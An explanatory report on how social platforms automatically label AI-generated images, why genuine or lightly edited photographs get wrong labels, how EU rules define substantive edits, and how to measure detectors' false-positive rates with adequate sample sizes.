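# False positives in automatic AI-content labels, and whether people keep heeding the labels

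## How automatic AI labels work and how they can be wrong

An AI label is a notice that a platform adds to a post to tell viewers it was generated or altered with artificial intelligence. The notice reads "AI info" on Instagram and "Contains AI-generated media" on TikTok. When platforms introduced these labels, they relied mostly on uploaders to disclose their use of AI. Platforms now also add labels automatically, using software that searches each upload for traces of AI. The software misses some AI-generated posts and labels some photographs and videos that people made without AI. A label on content that should not have one is a false positive. It casts doubt on the person who made the work and gives viewers who notice the mistake a reason to take later labels less seriously.

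### Four routes to a label

The simplest way for a post to get a label is for the uploader to declare that it is AI-generated. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram require creators to declare realistic AI-generated material, though Instagram's rule covers video and audio but not still images. X makes declaration optional. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of labelling on these four platforms in August and September 2026. Creators had applied roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, the only two platforms where the data showed who had applied them.

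A platform can also label the output of its own AI tools. YouTube does this for videos made with its generators Veo and Dream Screen, and TikTok does it for its AI effects. There is little doubt that AI was involved in these cases, because the platform ran the tool itself.

For files made elsewhere, platforms look for provenance signals, which are information in or attached to a file about how it was made. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software that supports it writes a manifest, a list of statements about which tool made the file, what edits followed, and whether AI performed them. The software adds a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, and signs it all with a private key. Anyone can then check whether the content or the manifest has changed since. C2PA states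 that a valid credential does not mean the recorded information is true, and that people can remove the credential from the file.

Invisible watermarks are harder to lose than metadata. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermarking system. After a model generates an image, a neural network called an encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and a matching decoder later looks for the pattern. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. OpenAI puts both a SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata on the images its products generate, because a watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata, while metadata can hold more detail.

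The last route is a classifier, a model that estimates from the content alone how likely it is that AI generated it. Gowal and colleagues regard such detectors as generally less reliable than provenance signals, but a classifier is the only automatic way to catch an AI-generated file that never had marks or has had them removed. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that from May 2026 it would label videos automatically when its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use that the creator had not declared. It has not published how the detection works, though a system meant for undeclared videos presumably judges at least some of them by their content. Creators who think the system got it wrong can change the label themselves, unless YouTube's own tools made the video or C2PA metadata marks it as fully generated. YouTube evidently trusts those two kinds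 of evidence more than its detector.

### One photograph, from editing to label

Suppose a photographer uses Photoshop's Remove tool to erase a speck that sensor dust left in the sky of a street photo. The speck disappears whatever the generative AI setting, but the setting determines whether the file carries a record of AI use. The Canadian Association for Photographic Art's *AI Tool Guidelines Permitted vs. Flagged Features* (2025) lists the Remove tool as safe when generative AI is off, and as adding Content Credentials when the setting is "Auto" or "Generative AI on". Since August 2026 Adobe has attached credentials automatically when someone uses a qualifying generative tool, and users cannot switch this off.

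A file may also keep its AI label after the AI-generated content has been deleted. In *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports*, a thread on Adobe's forum, the user ahweber (2026) complained that files made without AI were being marked as AI work. Another member replied that using any generative tool marks the file permanently, even if the user later deletes what the tool produced. The first user objected that a file should not count as AI if everything had been deleted except one drawn rectangle. One forum exchange is thin evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible because the manifest records that a tool ran, not what is in the finished picture.

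The standard has a field, the digital source type, with one value for an asset that a model created entirely and another for an asset that a model corrected or enhanced. These values should distinguish a retouched photograph from a fully generated image, but the distinction can be lost. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) includes a worked example in which AI enhances an existing asset, and the enhancing step carries the "created entirely" value. The first entry in the list of actions shows that the asset already existed, because it is "opened" where a newly generated image would have "created". A platform that checked only the digital source type would mistake a retouched photograph for a generated one.

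Platforms differ in which signals they read. In a March 2026 test by IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, Instagram seemed to read the industry's older, unsigned photo tag but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but could handle only the simpler of the two versions of C2PA in use. The same picture could therefore get a label on one site and none on another. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found that platforms also strip most signals from the files they host, so a copy that someone saves and reposts may have no record of its origin.

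A platform that reads the record still has to decide what to show. Meta puts "AI info" directly on posts whose signals indicate that AI created them, but since 2024 it has put the information in a menu for posts that AI only modified. Meta says that using an AI tool just to resize a picture or change its colours can leave a signal. On TikTok, tapping the label "Contains AI-generated media" can open a note reading either "AI-modified" or "AI-generated", so viewers who do not tap it may not learn which applies.

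If the photographer's file had carried no signals, a classifier might still have flagged it because of, for example, heavy smoothing or an odd pattern of light. That error would be harder to contest, since no entry in the file would explain it. Watermark detection can apparently go wrong too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, investigated five images shared by politicians that Google's detector had reported as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them denied this, and Google then updated the tool. Their denials are not proof, and the detector is a checking tool rather than a platform label, but any platform that read the same watermark in the same way could repeat the mistake on every copy of the image.

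### The four outcomes

Every upload ends in one of four ways.

| | Platform shows an AI label | Platform shows no label |
|---|---|---|
| Content should carry one | Hit | Miss |
| Content should not carry one | False positive | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of AI-generated items that receive a label. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that receive one. Engineers usually report these two figures because they can measure both by running a detector on files whose origin they know. A viewer's experience depends instead on the wrong-label share, which is the share of displayed labels that are false positives. Statisticians more often use its complement, the positive predictive value. The wrong-label share cannot be calculated from the false-positive rate alone, because it also depends on the hit rate and on the base rate, the share of all items that are AI-generated.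 If AI-generated items are rare, even a detector that rarely mislabels human work can produce a large share of wrong labels.

Watermark detectors and classifiers both give a file a score, and the platform shows a label when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold mislabels less human work but misses more AI-generated material. Gowal and colleagues set every watermark detector they compared to flag 0.1% of unmarked images, then measured how many marked images each one missed after ordinary changes such as compression. Signed metadata has no such score. For the photograph with the dust speck, the closest equivalent to a threshold is Meta's rule for which metadata entries trigger a visible label.

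### How much platforms label now

Tests so far have mostly measured how often platforms fail to label AI content. Indicator, an online publication that covers digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms in the autumn of 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. When it repeated the test with more than 200 items in March 2026, it found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105.

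The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues is more recent and broader. All four platforms they studied now label automatically. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded 17 files from ten popular generators to each platform that would accept them, and a day later 36 of the 59 uploads had a label. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube, which took only the videos, 5 of 8. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals, so most of the missing labels were due to platforms failing to read or act on those signals. YouTube may also use a classifier, because it labelled a video from the generator Luma in which the researchers had found a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal.

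To see what platforms label in practice, the researchers collected 10,722 recent posts by searching for keywords. Some keywords concerned AI itself. The others, such as "war", "flood" and "politician", concerned subjects where deception could harm the public, and on average 9% of the posts found through these had an AI label. Three of the researchers then examined 500 randomly chosen posts by eye. Among the 400 that came from the public-harm keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, which they defined as realistic generated or manipulated content that would falsely appear authentic. Fourteen of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. That count appears to include labels added by creators, so automatic detection alone may have caught fewer.

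These figures are rough. The upload test used 17 files from one account on one day, and the results for a single generator shift a platform's score by several points. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate to substantial before they resolved their differences by discussion. They coded a post as AI only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The posts were gathered by keyword, so they cannot represent a whole platform.

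Neither Indicator nor Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded genuine photographs to see how many the platforms would flag. The audit's closest evidence on false positives is five labeled posts in which the annotators found no clear sign of AI, even after spending a long time on each. Those posts could be false positives, but they could just as easily be AI content that the annotators failed to recognize, and the data don't show which.

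### What the law requires

Under Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, except that the marking duty applies from 2 December to systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). In the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) exempts standard editing, such as removing dust spots, from the marking duty, so the law would not have required a mark on the photographer's file. Platforms that merely host a post are encouraged but not required to preserve the marks that providers have embedded.

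Another law, the Digital Services Act, covers the platforms themselves. It requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on deceptive generated or manipulated content among the measures they can take. This is more an expectation than a requirement, though Commission guidance on elections repeats it. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, go further by placing duties directly on platforms, and the wording of the label depends on how strong the evidence is that the content is AI-generated.

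All this pushes platforms to label more content, but does much less to stop them from labelling it wrongly. The AI Act requires providers' marking and detection methods to be reliable. The European Commission takes this to include telling AI output accurately from other content, but its guidelines set no maximum error rate. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that neither the Digital Services Act nor any public guidance on it specifies how platforms should handle the risk of mislabelling. They expect the problem to grow if platforms turn to classifiers for files that have lost their signals.

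A platform can therefore lower its threshold to raise its hit rate, and no rule limits how far it can go. Viewers might impose a limit if they start to ignore the labels. The Commission's guidelines already caution chatbot providers against notices so frequent that users develop "banner blindness", and hospitals have struggled for years with staff who stop responding to monitors that sound for no good reason. But those cases involve too many warnings or too many false ones, in settings quite unlike a social media feed, and may not show whether people also stop heeding an AI label once they know that it is sometimes wrong.

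## Deciding what counts as a wrong label

The share of AI labels that are wrong depends on which posts should have one. Suppose a platform displays 100 labels. Sixty are on wholly generated pictures, 25 on photographs in which someone used AI to add or remove an object, 12 on photographs where an AI tool only removed dust or adjusted the colours, and 3 on photographs that no AI tool touched. If any use of AI deserves a label, 3 of the 100 are wrong. If a picture deserves one only when AI created or changed what it shows, 15 are wrong. If labels belong only on wholly generated pictures, 40 are wrong.

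The choice of definition also affects the hit rate and the false-positive rate. Leaving a retouched photograph without a label is a miss under the first definition but correct under the other two. If a platform narrows its definition, both rates will probably rise even though its software has not changed. A claim that fewer than 1% of human-made photographs get a label means little unless the platform explains whether a photograph counts as human-made after AI has removed one speck from it.

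### Three different complaints

People who complain about wrong AI labels may mean different things. The simplest complaint is that the label is on work made without AI. Such a label is a false positive under any definition, whether a classifier misclassified the picture or the platform misread the file.

A nuisance label is harder to classify. An AI tool was used, but it changed so little that the label tells viewers nothing useful, as with the photographer who removed a speck of sensor dust. The hospital equivalent is an alarm that correctly reports a reading nobody needs to act on. It makes sense to count nuisance labels separately from labels on untouched work, because they need a different remedy. Raising a classifier's threshold may spare some untouched photographs, but it doesn't affect labels triggered by metadata that accurately records a trivial edit. To remove those, the platform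 has to change which metadata records trigger a label.

Viewers sometimes misunderstand a correct label. If a health agency illustrates sound advice with a generated picture, some viewers might take the AI label to mean that the advice is false. Earlier user studies, which Rijsbosch and colleagues review, found that people are confused about what AI labels mean and that the labels can reduce belief in true claims made with AI-generated content. Counting these misunderstandings as detection errors would attribute a wording problem to the detector, but they still matter when measuring how often labels leave people with a false belief.

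These problems can also occur together. A viewer who sees "Made with AI" on a real photograph with one speck removed may conclude that the whole scene is invented. Meta faced this problem in 2024.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024, after the Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions criticised its policy on manipulated media. The label appeared when uploaders said they had used AI or when Meta's systems found an industry-standard signal of AI use in the file. Photographers soon found it on pictures they regarded as ordinary photographs.

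One of them was Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. Instagram had labelled his scan of a 35mm film photograph of the Boston Celtics player Larry Bird. According to PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags* (2024), Souza suspected that Adobe had changed its cropping tool, so that he now had to "flatten" an image, or merge its layers, before saving it as a JPEG. His guess fits what Meta has since said about AI resizing tools leaving a signal in a file. The label later disappeared from his pictures, according to *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*, by the German technology site heise. Heise also found the opposite error on Meta's platforms, where photorealistic AI pictures of tiny houses, some with bizarre staircases, had no label.

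Another photographer, Peter Yan, asked the head of Instagram on Threads why his picture of Mount Fuji had the label. He wrote that he had not used generative AI, only Photoshop "to clean up some spots". PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* reports that he had in fact used a generative tool to remove a rubbish bin. Yan may have been sincere, because Photoshop offers generative and older retouching tools side by side, and users may not know which kind they used. A photographer's word is therefore weak evidence that no AI was used on a file.

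PetaPixel, a photography news site, then tried the edit itself. Its staff used Photoshop's Generative Fill tool to remove a tiny speck from a photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul, and Instagram labelled the uploaded result "Made with AI". When they removed the speck with the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or the Clone Stamp instead, no label appeared, although the picture looked the same. They also pasted the Generative Fill version into a new document and saved it. Instagram did not label this copy, even though it contained the same generated pixels.

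The test used one photograph, and some users reported that Generative Fill did not always trigger the label. Still, the pasted copy is good evidence that Instagram relied on a record in the file rather than on the look of the picture. It also shows how easily someone could avoid the label on purpose.

Meta first responded in late June, saying that it was evaluating its approach and wanted its labels to "reflect the amount of AI used in an image". In July it changed the wording to "AI info". Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* quotes Meta's explanation that retouching tools had added industry-standard indicators to content with only minor modifications. Meta gave much the same account in a case study for the Partnership on AI, which publishes a framework for handling synthetic media. The Partnership's summary, *How Meta updated its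 approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, says Meta found that content with minor AI edits was getting the label, which surprised many creators, and changed the wording to cover content "made or edited" with AI.

Both accounts describe nuisance labels. They explain Yan's picture and PetaPixel's, but Souza's only if some AI tool had altered his scan, which he did not believe. They also suit Meta, because they attribute the problem to other companies' metadata and creators' expectations. The metadata may well have been accurate, but Meta had chosen to treat any sign of AI editing as grounds for labelling a picture "made" with AI.

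### The complaints of September 2026

Two years later, Instagram users were again complaining that photographs edited with ordinary tools, including the background remover in the design app Canva, carried an "AI Content" label while AI-generated images went unlabelled, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge. AInauten's *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)*, another digest of the same article, reports users' complaints that Meta labelled images they had neither created nor edited with generative AI.

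These are users' accounts, and Yan's mistake is a reason to be careful with them. gen-ai.news suggests several possible causes, including badly read metadata and an overly broad detection model, but acknowledges that the real cause is unclear. It also correctly points out that background removal is an old technique that does not need generative AI, but this does not establish what Canva's tool wrote into the files. These were nuisance labels if the tool recorded AI use, but they may have been outright false positives if a classifier reacted to the look of a cut-out subject.

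The complaints are more puzzling because Meta's own display rule puts the notice in a menu when AI has only modified an image. If users saw the label directly on photographs with the background removed, either Meta was not following this rule or its systems classified the photographs as AI creations. That misclassification could happen if editing software recorded a retouched picture as entirely generated, as in C2PA's worked example of an enhanced asset.

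Meta has confirmed only that errors are possible. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that Instagram announced stricter enforcement against undeclared AI content on 2 December 2026 and said that its systems "may not always get this right". Instagram was not replying to the September complaints, and its admission does not establish that any particular photograph had a wrong label. Hutchinson expects the stricter enforcement to produce more false positives.

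Those false positives will also harm creators more. Creators must now declare realistic AI-generated still images too, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta will limit the reach of undeclared content that its systems detect until the creator either declares it or successfully asks for a review. A photographer whose genuine picture is flagged therefore has a reason to accept a false label to recover the audience. The rule exempts images with minimal edits, so whether a lightly edited image must be declared depends on what Meta considers minimal.

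### The Commission's line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) are more detailed. They exempt standard editing from the marking duty, along with any AI use that does not substantially alter the material or its meaning. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the Commission treats cropping, colour adjustment, compression, rescaling and minor technical corrections as standard edits. It treats removing, replacing or inserting objects as a change of substance, and also modifying a face or combining images in a way that changes how a subject appears. A picture that is mostly a genuine photograph can still count as manipulated.

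An edit beyond this line does not automatically need a visible label. The AI Act requires visible disclosure only for deepfakes, which must resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The draft guidelines listed noise reduction and background adjustments among the AI edits that do not necessarily create a deepfake. According to the European Outdoor Group, a trade association that compared the two versions, the final text keeps this principle but makes the answer depend on context, including whether the edit affects how authentic or truthful the picture seems. The Commission also wants the assessment to consider audiences such as children, elderly people and others with little experience of digital media.

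An edited picture can therefore need a machine-readable mark but no visible label. A platform that shows a label wherever it finds a mark will label many pictures that the Commission would not call deepfakes.

Platforms do not have to use this line. The guidelines are not binding, and the AI Act imposes no disclosure duty on platforms that only host other people's posts, or on many private users. Rijsbosch and colleagues still used the guidelines to judge platforms, because the passage on "prominent markings" in the Digital Services Act describes deceptive content in very similar words. They needed several rounds to turn the guidelines into instructions for annotators, partly because the Commission often gave no concrete guidance for the variety of posts on social media. When three of them separately coded the first 50 posts, they agreed between 74% and 98% of the time, depending on the question.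 A platform's reviewers could have file histories, which these annotators lacked, but they would probably still disagree about some edits. If they disagree about one photograph in ten, their judgements cannot confirm a false-positive rate of 1%.

The Commission reads the Digital Services Act as covering manipulated content whatever technique produced it, including computer graphics and manual editing. By that standard, a deceptive composite made by hand needs a marking as much as an AI-generated one does, but a "Made with AI" label on it would be false. A platform with only an AI label must either leave such a picture unmarked or mislabel it.

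### Four hard cases

**Dust removal** is the easiest case, since it closely resembles the minor technical corrections that the Commission counts as standard edits. A speck of dust on the sensor was never part of the scene, so removing it makes the photograph more accurate. It is slightly unclear whether the mark in PetaPixel's test was dust, because PetaPixel calls it a speck of dust in one caption and a "tiny mark" in another, and the screenshot circles a spot on a building's wall. If the mark was on the wall, someone could say that the edit removed part of the scene, but no sensible reviewer would say that it changed the picture's meaning.

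Yan's case is different because he removed an object, a rubbish bin. PetaPixel regards this as normal practice for photographers, and it is, but the Commission counts it as a change of substance. The law firm Covington found the same position in the draft. On this view, Yan's file should carry a machine-readable mark. Whether viewers need to see a label depends on how he uses the picture. Few people would feel deceived by a holiday photograph of Mount Fuji without the bin, but more might if it accompanied an article about how clean the mountain is.

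Whether a label for **background removal** is wrong depends on what replaces the background. If a shop cuts out a shoe and puts it on plain white, nobody will think the white is a real place, and a label would be a nuisance. If someone cuts out a politician and puts her in front of a crowd at a rally, the picture falsely shows her there. The same tool could make both cutouts and leave the same record. Instagram users who complained about labels after using Canva's tool may well have had a good case, but exempting every file that has been through a background remover would also exempt the rally picture.

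**AI sharpening of an old news photograph** may be the hardest of the four. In October 2026 Brendan Keefe, an investigative reporter at the Atlanta TV station WANF, posted a picture about his coverage of the Enron scandal 25 years earlier. *That Pesky AI Label* (2026), on FTVLive, a website about the TV news business, reports that he had apparently used AI to improve it. When a "Made with AI" tag appeared, he deleted the post and replaced it with the blurry original.

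It is not clear from this account whether the tag was a nuisance. According to Covington, the draft guidelines treated noise reduction as standard editing and the colouring of black-and-white pictures as substantive. Sharpening could be either, because some software only increases the contrast along existing edges, while a generative model can fill in detail that the original never recorded. It may give a blurred face eyes or a mouth that the person did not have, and the Commission counts modifying a face as substantive. News pictures also need more caution, since people use them as evidence. An analysis of the draft on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives altered images in journalism as an example of an edit that may affect authenticity. A sensible rule would be to label generative sharpening of a news picture whenever the picture contains a face or legible text. "Sharpened with AI" would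 describe a photograph of a real event much better than "Made with AI".

Inserting one object clearly crosses the Commission's line, even if the rest of the picture is untouched. This is a problem for Meta, which said in 2024 that it wanted labels to reflect how much AI went into an image. A gun added to a demonstrator's hand may change the picture's meaning while taking up less than 1% of it, whereas an AI colour adjustment can alter every pixel without changing anything important. Meta's display rule has the same weakness. The gun and the dust removal both count as modifications, so the information about either would go into the menu, where few viewers are likely to look. The rule avoids a nuisance label on the picture with the dust removed, but in effect leaves the one with the gun unlabelled.

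Inserted objects do not all call for the same treatment. The AI Act has a lighter disclosure duty for deepfakes in evidently artistic or satirical works. A dragon added over a city would fool hardly anyone. A realistic bird added to a landscape is more debatable, because someone who cares about photographs as records would want a label, while someone who just likes the picture might not.

### What a vaguer label costs

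Meta's labels became harder to fault when it changed the wording from "Made with AI" to "AI info". "Made with AI" is misleading on a photograph with a speck removed, but "AI info" hardly claims anything. In the example at the start of this section, 97 of the 100 labels are on pictures that involved AI in some way, so "AI info" would be accurate on all 97. But viewers couldn't tell the 60 wholly generated pictures from the 37 edited photographs, so Meta would have reduced its number of false labels by giving people less information.

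Meta said it changed the wording partly because the old label did not always provide enough context, but the new label provided no more. A spokesperson confirmed to Engadget that the menu behind the label would stay the same, with a general description of generative AI and a note that Meta may add the label when its systems can read AI signals. A viewer who tapped the label did not learn which tool someone had used or what it had changed.

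The new wording was still an improvement for photographers, since it no longer described their pictures as generated. Meta probably helped them more when it later moved the information about modified content into the menu, because that removed the label from view. Both changes left viewers worse off, since they lost a clear statement about generated pictures and now have to open a menu to learn about an inserted object.

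More specific wording would avoid some of this. "Object added with AI" is short and informative, and a C2PA manifest can contain the list of edits needed for such a label, although many files reach platforms without a manifest. Labels can also warn about the risk of deception instead of describing how a picture was made. The Oversight Board (2026) took this approach when it found that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on a post that did not meet Meta's threshold for removal but could mislead the public on an important matter at a critical time. People can learn much more from such a label than from "AI info", but someone has to judge the likely harm as well as the origin of the content, and can get either wrong.

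The wording of a label affects how much evidence a platform needs before showing it. A single metadata entry may be enough for "AI info", but "Made with AI" should require good evidence that a model created the picture. A platform that uses one threshold for both will either accuse people too readily or withhold harmless information.

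## Measuring the false-positive rate

To measure how often it labels human work by mistake, a platform needs items that it knows people made without AI. It resizes, compresses and re-encodes them as it would any upload, scores them with its detector, and counts how many would get a label at the threshold in use. If 12 of 10,000 genuine photographs would get one, the false-positive rate is 0.12%. This figure can be wrong by a factor of a hundred if the photographs, the processing or the threshold differ from those on the platform.

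### Preparing the test

Text is the easiest content to trace to a human, because anything published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is very unlikely to contain AI writing. Old photographs are less useful for testing because cameras have changed. To test detectors on ordinary phone pictures, von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, collected about 935,000 photographs from the web, using the camera details stored in the files and filtering out screenshots and illustrations. Of the pictures whose phone model they could date, only 0.03% came from phones released in 2021 or later. Newer phones merge several exposures and repair detail with neural networks, so detectors may have more trouble telling their genuine photographs from generated ones. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, reports an experiment in which most detectors were less accurate on raw iPhone images. To test on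 newer phones, a platform can have people take new photographs with current models and keep the originals. Photographs with small AI edits belong in a separate set.

Compression can make a real photograph look more like AI output. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports that compressing real images in WebP, a common web format, raised their AI scores by about one standard deviation in two versions of a detector, while the scores of generated images hardly changed. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of uncompressed photographs, that shift would raise the false-positive rate to about 9%. A test on the original files would not reveal this increase. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of five detectors misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, including 66 false positives. The misclassified images were more heavily compressed than the rest.

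Some test sets also contain incidental differences between real and generated images that reveal which is which. Pandey (2026) found in *Déjà VAE* that every real picture in Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated pictures is. A program that checked only the width would score almost perfectly on Chameleon but be useless on a platform. In another benchmark, GenImage, the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files, so Pandey re-saved all of them as JPEG before scoring.

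The choice of threshold can matter even more. One of the twelve detectors that von Stryk and Keuper ran on their phone pictures, UnivFD, flagged 0.2% of 9,115 photographs at one threshold and 39.1% at another. Each threshold made the false-positive rate equal the miss rate, the first on a set of older generated images and the second on a modern set. A platform that wanted few wrong labels would not choose its threshold this way, so 39.1% does not predict the rate users would see. But a vendor's false-positive rate is of little use to a platform that uses a different threshold.

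Pandey set thresholds using only real photographs, which is safer because nobody has to guess which generator people will use next. The method is to score one batch of photographs, set the threshold so that only 5% score higher, and then measure the false-positive rate on a different batch. The second batch is necessary because a threshold will usually do better on the photographs used to set it than on new uploads.

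### What accuracy leaves out

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five image detectors in April and May 2026. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that NewsGuard used 15 genuine images of the US-Iran war from sources such as Reuters and The Associated Press, and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of AI. ScamAI flagged six of the 15 images (40%), ZeroGPT three, AI or Not one, and Hive and Sightengine none. The five tools were wrong in 10 of 75 verdicts overall (13.3%), but their individual rates ranged from 0% to 40%.

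ScamAI advertises 95.3% accuracy and AI or Not 98.9%. Both figures could be correct for the vendors' own test sets and still be of little use to a photographer. Accuracy is the share of all items classified correctly, so it doesn't separate human-made items labeled as AI from AI-generated items the detector misses. A detector that is 95% accurate on 1,000 human-made and 1,000 AI-generated items makes 100 errors. Its false-positive rate is zero if all 100 are missed AI-generated items, and 10% if all 100 are human-made items labeled as AI.

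Detectors with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of errors. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) compares Pangram with rival text detectors, none of which reached 95% accuracy. GPTZero missed about 10% of the AI-generated text, while Originality.ai flagged about 9% of the human text. These results are now old and come from a company testing its competitors. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a detector for an experimental social media feed on 200 real images and 200 that AI had generated or edited. The detector was only 74.75% accurate, but most of its errors were misses, and it flagged just 4.5% of the real images.

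Accuracy also changes with the mix of items. On a platform where people made 95% of the uploads, software that never labelled anything would be 95% accurate. Researchers often prefer AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI-generated item a higher score than a random human-made one. AUC does not depend on the mix, but it summarises performance across every possible threshold, including many that no platform would use. Comparing how much AI content each detector catches at the same false-positive rate is more useful.

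NewsGuard also asked chatbots to edit the 15 pictures. After an edit that improved the lighting and blurred parts of the background, Hive and Sightengine each flagged 27% of them, ZeroGPT 80%, AI or Not 87% and ScamAI 93%. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that the company's model is meant to flag real pictures with an AI filter, so most of its labels were correct by the company's own definition. On a platform that exempts minor edits, those labels would be nuisance labels. When the edits changed the meaning of a picture, Sightengine flagged only five of 15. AI or Not flagged all 15, although it had flagged only one untouched photograph.

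### How many items a claim needs

Hive's perfect result on 15 photographs is weak evidence that it rarely mislabels real images. Blachez and colleagues also describe a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that Hive scored as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background. ScamAI's 40% false-positive rate is imprecise too. It comes from six errors in 15, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate on such pictures runs from about 16% to 68%.

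If a detector makes no errors on *n* independent items, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A detector that makes no errors on 3,000 items therefore has a rate under 0.1%, with 95% confidence, and supporting "under 0.01%" takes 30,000 items without an error. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so "under 0.1%" then requires about 4,700 items.

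Published tests are often much smaller than that. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, checked Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts and reported a "zero false positive rate". In one condition of *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither detector flagged any of 306 academic texts from 2013–2015, and the paper gives the confidence interval as 0.0% to 0.0%. Resampling the 306 texts would produce that interval, because no resample can contain an error that the original set lacks. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of three text detectors available in June 2026. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the economists Jabarian and Imas, reports a larger test of four detectors.

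| Test with no false positives | Human-made items | Highest rate the result allows (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hive and Sightengine, in Blachez and colleagues | 15 | 18% |
| Pangram and GPTZero, in *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 1.5% |
| Pangram and GPTZero, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 306 | 1.0% |
| Pangram and GPTZero, in Epoch AI | 495 | 0.6% |
| Pangram at a threshold of 0.5, in Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0.15% |

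Even the largest of these cannot support a claim of "under 0.1%". Jabarian and Imas also compare detectors under what they call policy caps, which are limits on the false-positive rate that a policymaker sets in advance. Their strictest cap is 0.01%, but one error in their 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, so a detector can meet any cap below 0.05% on their data only by making no errors.

Test items may also be less independent than they look. Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 writers. If a detector tends to misjudge particular writers, the effective sample is closer to 99 than to 495, and the upper bound is closer to 3%. Pandey's 4,491 real test images were made from 499 photographs, so Pandey resampled whole photographs when calculating the uncertainty.

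A false-positive rate that is tiny per item can be substantial per person. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who posts 200 photographs a year has an 18% chance of at least one wrong label, if the errors are independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows this effect in applications to an American master's programme. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero classified 0.1% to 0.3% of essays as AI-written with high confidence. Because each applicant submitted several essays, 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one flagged.

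### Results at a fixed false-positive rate

Detectors published by researchers do poorly on recent images when false positives have to be rare. Von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve detectors on 10,000 images from a 2026 competition that mixed real pictures with modern AI-generated ones. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, the best detector caught 13.5% of the AI images, and at 1% the best caught 3.8%. Several of the twelve had a published AUC of 0.99 or higher on their original test sets. They tested the detectors as first released, and regularly updated commercial products probably do better.

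Pandey's own detector, which uses traces left by the part of an image generator that turns its internal data into pixels, caught 87.5% of the generated images in GenImage at a 5% false-positive rate. Resizing and re-saving the images once, or blurring them slightly, reduced the performance of the detector's trained versions by 19 to 27 percentage points. A 5% false-positive rate is far too high for a platform because it would wrongly label one genuine photograph in twenty as AI-generated.

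The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes a test in which detectors recognised real images better than fake ones, and most of them missed AI alterations to real photographs. This is consistent with a high threshold for flagging an image as AI, but some products behave quite differently, as NewsGuard's results for ScamAI show.

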